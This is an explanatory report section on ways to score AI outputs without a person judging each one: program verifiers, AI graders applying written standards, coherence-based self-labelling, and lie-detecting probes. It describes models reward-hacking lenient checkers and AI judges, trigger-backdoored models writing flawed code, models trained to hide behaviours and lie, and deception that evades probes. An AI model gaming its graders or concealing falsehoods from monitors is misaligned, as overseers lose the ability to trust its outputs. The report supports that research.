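Developers can go further than planting bugs by scoring outputs without asking a person to judge each one. They can have a program test the output, have an AI grader apply a written standard, or try to draw on what the model has learned. People still influence the result, but mostly earlier, when they write the tests, the standard or the question put to the model.

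### Outcomes a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program called a verifier. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains, the verifier compares a model's answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests. In a common version of the method, the model writes several answers to one problem, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training program calculates

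advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

When the reward depends on running a program, a confident tone doesn't raise it, because tone doesn't change what the program returns. Human judgement still matters, because people choose the problems and write the reference answers and tests, and their oversights affect the resulting rewards.

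An incomplete set of tests is still a proxy for correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, researchers expanded the tests for a set of programming problems 80-fold, and measured success fell by up to 29%. In another, an automated attacker found wrong repairs that passed a software benchmark's tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Checkers for mathematical answers more often make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, many of which differed from the reference only in formatting.

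Formal proofs come closest to removing the problem. The proof checker Lean verifies every step, so persuasive writing can't hide a gap. But Lean only checks the proof against a formal statement, which someone has to translate from the original problem. If the translator accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions, Lean will accept a proof of anything. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

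How much damage a verifier's errors do depends on whether the policy can exploit them. Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, at random. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a right one 1 − b, so the difference is

1 − a − b

With a at 10% and b at 20%, right answers still earn 0.7 more on average, and the model learns the right thing more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the noise. (A Llama model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance isn't universal.)

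In another experiment, researchers rigged a checker for arithmetic problems to accept any answer containing the trigger word "python". The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. The difference between random and systematic errors is much the same with human raters, and replacing them with a program doesn't remove it.

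Researchers usually discover such exploits after training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports an experiment that tracked them as they developed. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on deliberately degraded checkers, while an exact checker scored every output without affecting training. In every replication, training on one overly lenient checker led to a lower true reward than training on the exact checker. The model exploited another lenient checker even more.

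### Standards written in words

Most of what people want from an assistant has no test suite, but developers can describe the standard in writing and have a model apply it. Anthropic calls its description of how Claude should behave a constitution, and OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. A rubric is usually shorter and lists the criteria for one kind of task.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that turned a written standard into a training signal. The standard was a single sentence, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". A pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had not yet learned from any human ratings, labelled the sentence true or false for each of 5,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant on 250,000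 attempts at mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks.

They also trained a second assistant, using a reward model that had learned from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. Another Anthropic reward model scored the two assistants about the same overall. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. A higher score from this reward model doesn't establish that an answer is correct.

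The team also tested the reward models directly. In these tests, 5,000 human labels gave better results on average than the model's own. On two difficult sets of comparisons, the reward model trained on human labels was right 66% of the time, while most of the others were close to guessing. But the benefit of human labels depended on having thousands of them, since 5,000 of the model's own labels beat 512 human ones by 6%.

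For a full constitution, developers would repeat the process for each principle. Wen, Ankner and colleagues add that people would still have to check whether the model interprets the constitution as they intended.

A written rule can settle questions that comparisons leave open, such as how much worse dangerous medical advice is than a spelling mistake. Developers can write that no amount of polish makes up for dangerous advice, and that a confident tone is no merit in a wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of behaviour can supply normative assumptions like these. A rule can also cover cases that nobody has rated yet, and outsiders can read it and object to it, which is hard to do with comparisons covering 33,000 prompts.

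The grader still has to interpret words such as "helpful", just as raters do. Examples can clarify the meaning, but someone has to choose them. Human ratings can also influence the rubric itself, as they did when the rubric-writing model was rewarded for ranking reports the way people had.

Graders also make mistakes. In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model checking mathematics accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Llama-3-70B accepted answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time. When researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to overwhelm an AI judge with complicated code, and the researchers stopped this by adding a check on style.

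Graders can miss a larger share of errors as the model being trained improves, which is more worrying than failures a developer would notice at once. One verifier that worked without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Adding more graders may not help much, because nine leading AI judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes.

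### Whether preferences are the right target

This report has so far treated ratings as imperfect evidence of what the developers want. Some philosophers and computer scientists object to the separate view that satisfying people's preferences is itself the goal. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. They think a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which is different from doing whatever its user prefers.

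They point out that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Raters usually apply criteria such as harmlessness rather than choosing what they personally would enjoy reading, so their choices are data about a standard. InstructGPT's raters, for example, were instructed whether to put helpfulness or truthfulness first.

A tax adviser's client may prefer to hear that an expense is deductible when it isn't. An adviser who says it is deductible satisfies that preference but does the job badly. Defenders of preferences can reply that only informed preferences should count, and that a client who knew an audit was coming would prefer the truth. This reply works for many cases of flattery, but less well for a client who knows the law and wants help breaking it, because the adviser's role includes duties to other people.

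Who decides what the role requires is a harder question. For instance, people disagree about whether a good assistant should volunteer moral criticism, and a company that writes the answer into its specification is imposing its own preference. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests basing the principles on what people with different values would agree to after fair deliberation, and allows different principles for different kinds of AI system. People's preferences would then help shape the standard without determining the verdict on each answer.

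The objection seems right about the tax adviser, but it changes what developers aim for and does little to help them measure it. A student who misses a bug will misreport the program's quality whether the rating is meant to express a preference or apply a norm.

### Labels that fit together

Claude labelled the 5,000 pairs by a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It relies on the idea that a pretrained model already has concepts such as "correct solution" from human writing. Labels that follow one such concept should be easy to predict from one another. The method gives a set of labelled examples the score

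α · Σ log P(label | example, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum runs over all examples and measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest. A contradiction occurs, for instance, if the labels imply both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Without a penalty for contradictions, the search could label every example "true", and the labels would be perfectly predictable but useless.

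The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, assigns it the model's most probable label given the other labels, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. It keeps every change that raises the score, and it keeps a change that lowers the score by d with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and gradually falls. A 5-point drop has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step but only a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some worse changes early helps the search recover from a bad start.

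Llama models trained on these labels judged mathematical solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models trained on the correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. Models far outperform people at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. On this task, ICM and training on the correct labels both reached about 80% accuracy, while human annotators reached 60%.

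On a set of chatbot comparisons, ICM reached 68.0% and training on human ratings reached 65.5%. The test counted the majority choice of four raters as correct, so ICM predicted the majority better than a model trained on single raters' choices did, by avoiding some of the raters' random errors. This isn't a direct win over raters, because if most of them shared a bias, copying it would have raised ICM's score.

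Wen, Ankner and colleagues also built a task at which ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and they labeled every poem containing the word "sun" as the better of its pair. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and it did no better than guessing because its concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A related theoretical result in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that such methods succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generated the data.

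A model may also have the right concept but follow a more prominent one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a relative of ICM that needs less compute, and several other methods. When the task was to label whether political statements were factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On mathematics problems, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added a note that some character agreed with one of two solutions. Adding exclamation marks had a much smaller effect. So a method with no raters can still reproduce something like sycophancy, because agreement is a prominent feature of text.

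The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, since developers would most want these methods where they have no correct labels for comparison. Developers therefore have to use human judgement to test the methods on related questions with known answers, but those questions may lack whatever feature misleads the model on the real task.

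### Reading truth from activations

A probe bypasses the model's answers and looks at its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. The simplest kind computes

probability of a lie = σ(w · h + b)

where h is a list of activations and the weights w and b come from fitting examples that someone has labelled as honest or deceptive. Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random lie above a random honest statement. Guessing gives 50%.

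In their study of misled raters, Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had an AUROC of 99.3% on a model deliberately fine-tuned to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. The same method did no better than chance on misleading outputs that ordinary RLHF had produced unintentionally. The probe may have learned to detect the effects of the trigger, which a model that became persuasive through RLHF does not have. Such a model also may not represent its errors as errors.

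*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. The study used a probe to decide which answers a more expensive and more reliable rater should check. It simulated both raters, and about 73% of the time the cheaper one preferred an undetected lie to the truth. With the probe set to catch 99% of lies in the training data, undetected deception after training was 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model and 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model.

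But most of the lies used to test the probes came from models told to lie. Given a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same prompt, the probes picked out an instructed lie 90–100% of the time and a spontaneous one only 53–72%. At the normal threshold, they flagged 9% of spontaneous lies from one model and 2% from another. The spontaneous lies were subtle, and raters in a hurry would probably miss many of them too. Many worked by omission or euphemism, and a few disclosed the bad news almost as plainly as the honest answer.

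Probes meant to detect falsehood may instead track whether an answer follows instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, so they were mostly tracking obedience. The exception did badly on other tests. A new probe, trained on examples in which truth and obedience conflicted, scored perfectly on this test, as expected. It also stayed accurate when a model played characters such as a conspiracy theorist, which its training data had not included. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth worked on several others but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which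 are among the errors that developers using human ratings most need to catch.

Testing a lie detector is difficult because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that proving a model believes something it denies already requires a way to detect the lie. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations, and used the models' written reasoning to confirm that they knew about it. Detectors that averaged 81–85% accuracy on lies that models were instructed to tell fell to between 50% and 65% on these models. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had picked models whose reasoning revealed what they knew.

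The best result so far came a few months later, when Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' work. On five of the eight, the probes reached AUROCs of 90–99.7%, with the written reasoning removed so that the text alone couldn't reveal which denials were false. The probes also detected false answers about politically sensitive topics almost perfectly in all but the smallest model. More varied training data evidently fixed some of the earlier failures. On the hidden goals, though, simply measuring how inclined the model was to admit lying when asked worked about as well as the probe.

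Even a perfect lie detector would only detect statements that the model believes are false. This would help with errors that the model recognizes and the rater misses, but not with errors that the model believes are true. A probe trained on examples labeled by people could also learn to predict what people would take to be true, as the human simulator in the vault story did.

### A summary nobody can fully check

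Zhao and colleagues list research reports among the tasks that have no automatic test of success. Suppose a model reads 300 papers and writes five pages on whether a drug prevents migraines, and a rater has one hour to judge the result.

| Fault in the summary | Program | AI grader with a written standard | Coherence or a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented quotation | Finds it by searching the cited paper | Finds it if it can open the paper | May flag it if the model knows it made the quotation up |
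| A misread figure | Finds it if someone has specified the right table entry | May find it by rereading the table | Probably misses it, because the model believes the figure |
| Three trials with no effect left out | Misses them without a list of relevant trials | May find them if it has all the papers and the standard requires contrary evidence | Probably misses them, because every sentence is true |
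| A mistake repeated throughout the literature | Misses it | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |

Rewarding only what the program can check would produce summaries full of accurate quotations, possibly all from trials that favoured the drug. Many raters would also like these summaries, since people tend to prefer answers with more citations.

The methods could work together in the case of the omitted trials. Before the model writes anything, an expert decides which kinds of trial count as relevant. A program lists the trials that qualify, and an AI grader checks that the summary reports each one fairly. A probe might then help choose which sentences the expert should look up in the hour available. The expert makes a few decisions that suit their expertise and doesn't have to judge all five pages.

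For the mistake that the whole literature shares, somebody has to run another trial.
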